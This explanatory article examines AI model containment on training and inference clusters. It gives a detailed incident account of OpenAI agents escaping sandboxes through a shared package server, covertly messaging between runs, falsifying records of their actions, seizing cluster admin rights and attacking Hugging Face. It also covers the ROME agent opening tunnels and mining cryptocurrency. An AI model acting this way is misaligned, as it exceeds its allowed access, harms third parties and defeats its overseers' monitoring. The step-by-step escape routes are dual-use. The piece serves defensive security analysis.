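# Why multi-node training and inference clusters complicate containment of capable models

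## How a cluster is built and what containment must hold

Developers train large AI models and serve them to users on clusters, which are groups of servers connected by fast links and managed by shared software. Each server is called a node and usually holds several GPUs, the processors that do a neural network's arithmetic. The model itself is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Containment means keeping the weights, the code that runs on the model's behalf, and the model's communications within limits the operator sets.

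Containing a model on one locked-down computer would be a fairly ordinary computer security problem. Clusters make it harder because the nodes share storage, networks, a scheduler, a software package server, and a layer of small management computers. Any of these may be a route around the boundary.

### Why one machine is not enough

A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights) is now mid-sized. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB.

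Training needs about eight times as much memory as the weights alone. For each parameter, a common setup stores a 2-byte working weight, a 2-byte gradient (which way to adjust the weight, and how strongly), a 4-byte master copy of the weight at higher precision, and two 4-byte running averages for the optimizer, which adjusts the weights. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion parameters.

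A current eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, has 2.3 TB of GPU memory.

- Weights: 2 / 2.3 ≈ 0.87 of a server
- Training state: 16 / 2.3 ≈ 7 servers, with almost nothing left over for intermediate results

The 0.87 may understate how much of the memory the weights would fill. For the previous eight-GPU model, the DGX B300, NVIDIA's user guide lists 2.3 TB, but its product page lists 2.1 TB, of which the weights would fill 95%.

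Training takes thousands of GPUs mainly because of time, not memory. According to NVIDIA, a single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of memory, so the whole training state would fit in one rack. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, which has only half a trillion parameters, on 6,144 GPUs in 21.9 days. At the same efficiency, a 72-GPU rack would need about five years. Eight GPUs would need about 46 years, even if the training state fitted on them, which it would not.

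For inference, which means running a finished model, the weights often do fit on one server. Operators can also shrink them. Reflection AI tested Beam on just four GPUs with weights of roughly 4 bits each. But every open conversation needs its own memory for the intermediate results of the text so far, and 2 TB of weights leave 0.3 TB or less for all conversations together. Each user's output also slows as more sessions open. On eight GPUs with 2-byte weights, Beam produced 135 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user with 8 sessions open, and 36 with 64 open. Serving 10,000 simultaneous sessions at the slower rate would take about 156 copies of the model. A service that runs on only one server also stops if that server fails.

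So operators run many copies of the model, and the weights sit in many places. This is true during training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the score for each attempt guides the next adjustment of its weights. Copies of the model have to run to generate those attempts. For Beam, about four in five of the roughly 10,500 GPUs ran these copies, outnumbering the GPUs that trained on the attempts by between 3.9 and 5.4 to one.

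### A training job and a request, followed through the cluster

A training job begins when a researcher submits it to an orchestrator, the software that places jobs on nodes and manages them. Slurm and Kubernetes are the usual choices; Reflection AI built its own scheduler on Kubernetes. The scheduler ranks the waiting jobs, picks healthy nodes, and stops or moves less important work to make room. To do this, the orchestrator's control plane (the part that controls all the machines) must be able to start and stop programs on every node. An infrastructure team normally holds that authority, and researchers can submit jobs within a quota.

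Once the job is running, its GPUs exchange data constantly. Inside a rack they use a scale-up link, NVLink in Beam's case, which gives each of 72 GPUs 1.8 TB per second. Between racks they use the scale-out network, which for Beam was a kind of Ethernet that lets one machine read or write another's memory directly, at 400 gigabits per second per GPU. The training software determines what the GPUs send, and network engineers decide which nodes can communicate. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, 2 TB of weights could cross a single GPU's connection in 40 seconds. The weights' size would therefore do little to slow a thief copying them between machines inside the data center, though it might slow one copying them out.

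The job also reads and writes shared storage. Reflection AI kept its training data in a cloud store and copied it to the cluster's network file system, which many nodes can use as if it were a local disk. Jobs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the rest of the training state, so that they can resume after a failure. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 63-node cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model, reports 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, during which the file store grew by about 510 TB. Storage administrators control such a store and give each job access to part of it. Anyone who can read one complete checkpoint has the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

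Every server has a management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer that can power the server on and off, update its firmware and control how it starts, whatever the main operating system is doing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, places these controllers on their own management network. Supermicro (2025), a server maker, similarly lists for one 32-GPU rack a compute network, options for a dedicated storage network, switches for ordinary management, and another switch for the controllers. The hardware's operator, often a cloud company rather than the model's developer, commands the controllers.

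Authority over a cluster can be split among several organizations. Five ran the cluster that Lablup studied: SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. They put compute, storage and management traffic on physically separate networks for performance, to keep the types of traffic from interfering with each other. Each node still connects to every network, so an intruder who controls one node has a connection to all of them.

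Reinforcement learning adds two more parts. One is the sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model's code is meant to stay while the model, say, repairs a program and runs the tests. Reflection AI drew its sandboxes from more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. The other is the package server, which holds software libraries so that code in a sandbox can install what it needs without open internet access. A platform team usually runs it and sets the rules. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a description of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's sandbox platform, show a sandbox with permission to fetch Python packages and no permission to fetch JavaScript ones. A package server is the classic transitive path, an indirect way out: the sandbox may reach the server, and the server may be able to reach further. (OpenAI's models left their sandboxes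 by this route in July 2026.)

As the Beam trainer updated the weights, the serving copies pulled each new version directly from the trainer's memory and relayed it to one another. For weeks, complete weights routinely moved between machines this way. A monitor that raised an alarm at every large transfer of weights inside such a cluster would go off constantly during normal operation.

A user's inference request takes a shorter path. It arrives at a gateway, which checks who is asking, applies limits and passes the request to a server that holds a copy of the model. The server's GPUs compute a reply, which goes back through the gateway. The serving team controls the gateway and the servers, while the user controls only the text of the request, unless the model has tools.

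### What a model on a GPU can do

The calculation on the GPU turns a sequence of tokens into a list of probabilities for the next token. Ordinary software picks a token from the list, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The calculation itself doesn't open network connections, read files or send commands to the scheduler. If a model writes a command to shut down a server, the result is a line of text. The model doesn't control any of the GPUs it runs on, even if its weights occupy hundreds of them.

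When a model has tools, a program called a harness reads its output, treats part of it as a command and runs that command. The model can then do whatever the account running the command can do, so the practical questions are where the command runs and what it can reach from there.

Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek separates trusted GPU servers from sandboxes full of untrusted, model-written code, with a single permitted path between them. The model's commands therefore run on machines that do not hold its weights, and code would have to cross back to the trusted side to reach the weights. The design is good, but two features complicate it. The platform runs some model-written programs on GPUs, sometimes with several containers sharing one GPU. It also lets AI agents hold management accounts through the same interface as people. An authorized agent can create subprojects and grant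 permissions, but only those it already has, so it has been given a small part of the control plane.

### Containers and virtual machines

The two main kinds of sandbox are the container and the virtual machine, which offers stronger isolation. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code in a container that exploits a serious flaw in that kernel may take over the host and everything else running on it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the host. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to escape.

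MicroVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, isolate code more strongly than containers, but fewer fit on a node. DeepSeek's nodes have run stably with 3,200 containers each, or with 800 microVMs. One job may need 32,000 sandboxes at once, and at those densities microVMs would take four times as many nodes. Huang and colleagues use containers for most software-engineering tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones. They also run the containers inside virtual machines, which protects the physical host but does less to protect containers from each other when several share one virtual machine and therefore one kernel.

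Neither a container nor a virtual machine protects the services that the sandbox is allowed to reach. If the rules let a virtual machine talk to the package server, code inside it can attack that server just as code in a container could.

### Three boundaries

"Containment" covers three separate promises, and one can fail while the others hold.

The weights boundary is meant to keep every copy of the model on systems approved to hold it. It has to cover the trainer's memory, every serving copy and every checkpoint. A thief with a storage administrator's password could copy the weights from storage without going through a sandbox.

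The sandbox boundary restricts code running for the model to what the operator has allowed it to reach. Code can cross this boundary and reach the public internet without the weights moving. That is still a serious failure, because the code can then attack other people's systems.

The run boundary keeps separate runs apart. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. Without that isolation, one run can pass answers to another and spoil a measurement, or find a password that thousands of other runs can then use. This is probably the easiest of the three boundaries to overlook, because runs may be able to cross it without leaving their sandboxes. For example, two runs that are both allowed to write to the same server can leave each other messages there.

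### Three kinds of adversary

An outside intruder starts with no access and has to steal a credential or find an exposed service. Another tenant, meaning a customer or team on the same infrastructure, starts with a valid account and the right to run code there. The model acting through its tools starts inside the sandbox, with whatever permissions its task came with. It may break out even without escape as a goal, if that looks like the quickest way to finish the task.

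In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. The talk used a scale from the research organization RAND that grades defenses by the attacker they can withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to a state's top-priority operation at level 5. The scale is useful for intruders, but it mostly measures skill and resources, and a model differs from an intruder because it starts inside the cluster. A strong outer firewall can stop a capable intruder and do nothing about code that the operator is already running behind it. Thiergart also held that no specification could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that strong containment would gain time. That is a judgment, not a result, but the point about insiders doesn't depend on it.

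Models also get many chances to test their containment during training. Beam's reinforcement learning produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in about four weeks. If one attempt in a million probed the sandbox, that would be about 100 probes. If a probe raised the score, training would make further probes more likely.

### What size does to the odds

Suppose each node in a cluster has a 0.1% chance of a serious misconfiguration, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* nodes has one is

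1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

If each node independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad node is about 10% in a cluster of 100 nodes and about 63% in a cluster of 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). Beam's pretraining used 1,536 nodes with four GPUs each, which raises the chance to 78%. Even a low error rate per node therefore makes at least one bad node more likely than not in a large cluster.

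Configuration errors tend not to be independent across servers, because operators install the servers from a common template and distribute common credentials. The same mistake is therefore usually on all of them or on none. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes and the template, which has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, is the only possible source of error. The chance of any bad node is then 0.1%, but a bad template makes all 1,000 nodes bad. If each node instead had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one bad node would be 63%. The expected number of bad nodes is one in both cases. Independent errors more often give an intruder a first foothold, while shared errors are rarer but expose every node at once. Real clusters have both kinds, and a shared credential can let an intruder who has compromised one node reach the others. Before the 2026 incident, many research workloads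 at OpenAI shared a single credential for the package server.

Lablup's figures are also evidence against independence, although they concern slow and broken hardware, not security. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the occasions on which operators kept a node out of a multi-node job, though operators acted partly on suspicion, so not all of these were proven faults. Another problem arose from many nodes working together. When 60 nodes loaded data at the same time at the start of training, loading took over eight hours instead of minutes. Tests on two to four nodes had shown nothing wrong, and the five organizations found the cause only after they put their measurements on one timeline. Nobody has shown that security faults behave the same way, but a clean security test on four nodes is probably weak evidence that a thousand nodes are secure.

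## How models at OpenAI used a shared package server to leave their sandboxes

Between May and July 2026, models that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their sandboxes through the server that supplied them with software. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The models used it to pass messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and then to reach the internet. On July 19 they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. During the same period, they also broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

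Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mainly one week in July. Two researchers from METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it.

### The intended design

Each training or evaluation run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Access varied by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched internet content under central rules.

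The package server, Artifactory, downloaded packages from public sites, cached them and passed them on. It therefore needed internet access, and every run that installed software needed access to it. Each permission was reasonable, but together they created a path from the sandbox to the internet through Artifactory. That path was blocked only as long as Artifactory's software worked as intended.

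OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, on July 21. That was true in the sense that the containers in the cybersecurity test at the center of the incident had no direct route to the internet.

### How the boundaries failed

Agents (models that work through tools) crossed a boundary at least ten times in ten weeks, usually through different weaknesses.

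| Date (2026) | What agents gained | Boundary that failed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | A way to leave notes for other runs | Run | Shared credential that could write files |
| May 26 | Internet access through Artifactory | Sandbox | Software flaw in Artifactory |
| June 26 | Administrator access to Artifactory | Sandbox | Unknown software flaw, plus the shared credential |
| July 8 | Internet access again | Sandbox | Unknown software flaw |
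| July 8 | A second message board | Run | Cache that accepted new directories without a login |
| July 9 | Control of the virtual machine around a container | Sandbox | Not public |
| July 13 | Administrator access to Artifactory again | Sandbox | Unknown software flaw |
| July 19 | Administrator access a third time | Run and sandbox | Key left in a readable cache |
| July 19 | Control of a node | Sandbox | Known kernel flaw |
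| July 19 | Administrator control of a cluster | Sandbox | Accounts with excessive permissions |

The agents' first message board was on Artifactory, the shared package server. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but wrote a file to the server in the process. Four days later, another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. In its reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent rated the idea as unlikely to work. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own.

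The agents could do this without breaking anything because their shared credential allowed them to write files, and every run that used it could read what the others had written. OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote to the server to April 20, before the board existed.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory, the package server, send requests to internet addresses of their choosing. Artifactory was allowed to reach the internet. A firewall monitoring the containers would have recorded their connections to Artifactory as permitted traffic. The agents relied partly on information from the message board, so the failure of the run boundary contributed to the failure of the sandbox boundary.

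On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused WebCache, the approved route to the web. They found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used Hugging Face's hosting feature to set up a small relay to other sites. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this incident to the July attack. The incident suggests that an approved route to the web is hard to restrict if any site it reaches lets visitors run programs.

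**Administrator access.** According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" research model on June 11. The model could reach Artifactory, including the messages there. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials and used it to give the ordinary shared credential administrator access. They created administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running their own commands on the server. This gave them control of the software on a machine with internet access, to which they had previously only sent requests.

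Late on July 4, agents generated so much activity that Artifactory became unavailable. Responders found the unauthorized accounts the next day and took the server offline. By July 6, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running, had removed the shared credential from new workloads, and had blocked the functions that agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

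The repair dealt with one flaw and one credential, but runs could still reach a server that could reach the internet. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 UTC on July 8, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online.

**The second board.** METR traced the main July board to one agent. The agent had noticed that Artifactory's cache listed what other runs were downloading, and that it could create directories there. About seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it put a request for help in a directory name. Other agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere on the server about five hours before that request. Removing the shared credential had not prevented this, because the cache accepted new directories without a login. As METR understands it, Artifactory's developers did not design the server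 to hide users' activity from each other.

Wiping the server also left the model unchanged. The agents that built the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during the run. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more natural for the agents to use Artifactory as a message board. If so, the tendency was in the model's weights, and cleaning the infrastructure could not remove it.

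On July 9, two agents separately escaped their container and got root access, which is full control of the operating system, in the virtual machine around it. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. It reached the internet through Artifactory, the shared package server, instead. It didn't need to escape the container to do this, since agents had already been reaching the internet through Artifactory for more than a day.

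On the same day, agents took over a customer's evaluation program on the cloud platform Modal, which gave them a computer outside OpenAI's network and more convenient internet access. From there they attacked Hugging Face, mostly between July 11 and 13.

Starting on July 9, agents used another previously unknown flaw to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache (the packaged program from which a container starts) with one of their own. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. But a package server distributes software to the machines around it, so an intruder who controls it may be able to reach those machines as well as the internet.

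On July 13, agents again used a previously unknown flaw to run code on Artifactory. They stole the key it used to sign credentials and forged an administrator's credential. On July 19, agents in separate runs, using a different internal model, found the stolen key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials in a part of the cache that anyone could read. They used these to become administrators without finding a new flaw.

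Also on July 19, agents in a sandbox noticed that the node running it had a recent, publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. They adapted a published exploit and took control of the node. Willison adds that excess permissions on some service accounts, which are accounts for programs, helped agents move through the cluster until they had administrator control of it.

By then the models had read 956 secrets (such as passwords and keys) from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no theft of model weights, but it has not said whether any of the secrets could have given access to a store that held the weights.

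OpenAI's table of events puts the reading of the secrets at 14:43, before root access on the node at 15:59. The kernel flaw therefore probably did not expose the secrets, and a prompt kernel update might have changed less than one would expect.

### What communication added

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. About 1,200 of these agents used the main message board. By the end of July 13, they had posted over 70,000 messages and files, close to 600 an hour, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

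The board let agents divide up work and keep it going after a run ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the result might help the others. Agents also developed ways to falsify records of their own actions and tested them on a small scale.

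A simple calculation shows why the run boundary matters so much. Suppose that getting out takes two separate discoveries, and that each run has a 0.1% chance of making each of them, independently. A run working alone needs both, which is a one-in-a-million event. With 1,200 isolated runs, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − 0.001²)^1200 ≈ 0.12%

If the runs can share what they find, it is enough for one run to make the first discovery and any other run to make the second:

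(1 − 0.999^1200)² ≈ 49%

The 0.1% figure is made up, and real discoveries are not independent. Still, the probability of escape in this example rises about 400-fold without any individual agent becoming more capable. In the July attack, the agents did chain together one another's discoveries. METR believes the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents probably would not have, though it says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

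### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from July 7 to 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed date from July 7 or later.

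They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the board and the intrusion. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts lacked short stretches or contained falsified entries.

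The material was far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The researchers caught it making several errors, found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not query the main research model, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

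The evidence is good for how agents behaved on the July board but weaker for the infrastructure. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the takeover of the cluster on July 19, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. Information about those comes mainly from OpenAI, though it says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Much of what OpenAI admits is embarrassing to it, which makes that part easier to believe, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

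### Why impossible tasks mattered

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but according to OpenAI they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, though a task that no model has solved may also just be hard. The estimate is higher than the 22% of tasks that no model has solved, perhaps because an agent can sometimes get a correct flag in another way.

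Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for a solution until their budgets ran out, which could take days. The tasks involved existing software, so stuck agents tried to download other versions of it or find instructions online. That led them to Artifactory, where they found traces of other agents. OpenAI found that the more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

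Impossible tasks had played the same role in training. The Google Drive task and the task with the missing protein file were both impossible by accident. OpenAI says it is difficult, at the scale of these training runs, to make sure that every problem can be solved as intended. Sometimes an agent solved a broken task by tampering with the system around it, and training rewarded the tampering. Broken tasks are therefore a containment risk as well as a measurement problem.

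The agents spent days attacking Hugging Face, but nothing on its systems could have improved their score. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag. So it would be risky to leave a system lightly guarded because it holds nothing an agent could use.

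### The alerts

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this early. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

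It went on for another week, until the server failed. The alert that led to the July 5 repair came partly because of this outage, and it might have come later if the agents had generated less traffic. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

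Stopping the run on June 27 probably would not have prevented what followed by itself, because the path through Artifactory would still have been there and the research model would still have picked up its habits in training. But a proper investigation of the message board might have led OpenAI to change the setup before restarting evaluations. Instead, it repaired a server and restarted them on July 7.

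After the incident, METR examined the part of the server's cache that had held the main board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to messages and files that agents had posted. METR's initial impression was that under 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary package use. A regular check of the cache's contents would probably have revealed this activity without anyone reading a model's reasoning.

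The next alert that OpenAI describes came on July 19 at 12:03, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts associated with Artifactory. Hugging Face had announced its break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the worst damage happened in between, when agents read the 956 secrets, took over the node and created a new administrator account.

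OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20, when it reported stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. During the cleanup, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version still running.

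OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its detection of exactly these behaviors with hindsight. Faster alerts also address only part of the problem, because in June the monitoring worked and people correctly identified the cause, but they let the run continue. A faster alert helps if someone has the authority and the instruction to stop the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

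### The ROME training run

A Chinese team had encountered a related problem earlier. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how the team trained ROME, an agent model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The team ran each task in its own sandbox, with its own network rules and a proxy to limit outgoing traffic.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first took it for an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the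 agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from the inside, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts had asked for either. The team explains both behaviors as side effects of reinforcement learning.

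The sandbox boundary failed here too, but *Let It Flow* does not explain how traffic got past the per-sandbox rules or how often this happened. The weakness could have been a bad setting, a software flaw or a path through some shared service. The evidence that the agent was responsible is fairly strong because it comes from two independent sets of records.

The ROME team did not know what had caused its alert, while OpenAI's responders knew the cause on June 27 but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. In both cases the warning came from ordinary network monitoring outside the sandbox. The teams could match the warnings to particular runs only because someone had kept training records with usable timestamps, a precaution that takes little effort on any cluster. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

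### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI stresses that the models were running without the safeguards in customers' versions. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because the test was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also lacked the production system prompt, which instructs a model to stay within bounds, and the review system, which uses a second model to check risky actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production prompt and harness could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

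These large effects are a good reason not to assume that the same model would behave this way for a customer. They are less convincing as an explanation of why containment failed.

A 100-fold reduction still leaves many attempts when the number of runs is large. If it had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the board, 12 would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the board. Those 12 might have found too little to build on. Nobody has tested this, but the two-discovery calculation above suggests that having fewer agents would help considerably. Even so, safeguards of this kind only make attempts rarer and leave the path open.

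The first escapes also happened during training in May, while the agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data, not in a cyber test. Classifiers that look for dangerous cyber tasks would not be expected to block those assignments, although they might have caught the attacks on Artifactory that followed.

To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to run it without the safeguards at some point. In those runs the infrastructure is the main thing containing the model, and OpenAI's failed to contain it. Some of the causes were common security problems that OpenAI could have fixed in advance, including a shared credential, an unpatched kernel and accounts with too many permissions. OpenAI could not have patched flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about, but it could have limited their effect by not giving a server with internet access to runs that were supposed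 to have none. After the incident, it removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

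## How one compromised worker at Hugging Face led to several clusters

After OpenAI's agents got out through the package server, they broke into Hugging Face through a dataset-processing program that runs on Kubernetes. About six and a half hours after first running a command there, they had administrator control of whole clusters. They needed software flaws to get in, but after that they mostly used valid credentials that had too many permissions.

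Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a short notice published on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, most of which achieved nothing. To reconstruct them, staff recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base and matched these with the company's own records. OpenAI's report describes the same attack from OpenAI's own evidence, so the two accounts can be compared.

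### How a dataset worker came to run foreign code

Hugging Face lets people preview the first rows of a dataset. To produce the preview, a worker (a background program that handles such jobs) has to open files that strangers uploaded. Each dataset can include a configuration that specifies where the worker should find the data.

At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent got a worker to open a dataset that pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The worker checked only remote addresses against its list of permitted ones, according to noze's summary of the reconstruction, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It therefore read its own settings, including passwords, and returned them as if they were rows of data. The worker had not yet run any foreign code. Within half an hour, Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board.

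About eleven hours later, the agents used a different flaw to run their own code. The worker's software accepted templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in, and it ran the contents of the blanks as code. OpenAI dates the first command on a worker to 16:07. Its agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face could have limited both flaws by opening uploaded files in a sandbox with no secrets or network access. A sandbox that only kept foreign code from escaping would not have prevented the first theft, since the passwords were already in the worker's settings.

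### Why a worker holds credentials

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers placed on the same node. Each pod has a service account, and by default Kubernetes puts a token for that account inside the pod so that programs there can make requests to the control plane. Many programs never need to make these requests, and operators can stop Kubernetes from adding the token to their pods.

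The dataset workers also had a fixed password for an internal database in their settings, as Delinea's *Every credential was a read* describes. They could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an address where programs on a cloud machine can get that machine's temporary credentials. A node needs these credentials to take part in the cluster. An ordinary pod rarely needs them, but it can request them unless the operator blocks the address.

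So code on a worker could act as the worker, as a user of the database, or as the node underneath.

### From worker to node

OpenAI reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's credentials and used them to read information about that node and its pod. The node's account had narrow rights, so the control plane rejected the agent's requests for wider lists of the cluster's contents and for its stored secrets, as intended.

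Agents running on the internal research model found a way around this. A node has to deliver tokens to the pods it runs, so Kubernetes lets it request them. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an analysis of the reconstruction by the security blog trackr.live, explains that the agents used the node's identity to request tokens for the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. They received tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver's service account had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

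The agents used this permission to create a privileged pod, which has almost all the powers of the machine it runs on, and gave it access to the node's whole file system. This gave them root access to the node at 19:53, less than four hours after the first command on a worker. They then spread to eleven nodes with pods that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents.

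Several restrictions could have stopped this. If pods had been unable to reach the metadata service, the agents could not have used it to obtain the node's identity. If the storage driver's account had lacked permission to create pods, its token would have been much less useful.

An admission policy could also have blocked the privileged pod. The control plane applies this kind of rule to a request after checking that the account has permission, and the rule can reject privileged pods regardless of which account requests them. Some system software, often including storage drivers, needs privileged pods, so the policy needs exceptions. An exception for everything the storage driver's account creates would have allowed the agents' pod.

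Since version 1.33, Kubernetes by default limits which services a node can request tokens for. But nearly every pod has a token for the control plane itself, so the agents' request would very likely have passed this safeguard, according to trackr.live.

### From node to connected clusters

Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. One of Hugging Face's production Secrets held 136 keys. Encrypting the stored data did not protect the keys, because the control plane decrypts a Secret for any account with permission to read it.

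One of the stolen credentials was for a connector, part of the tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Such a tool saves administrators from logging in to each cluster separately. The connector's account belonged to a built-in group with unrestricted administrator rights, and the same credential worked on more than one cluster. noze says the credential was used at 22:43 and attributes the group membership to a configuration error. Hugging Face says the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

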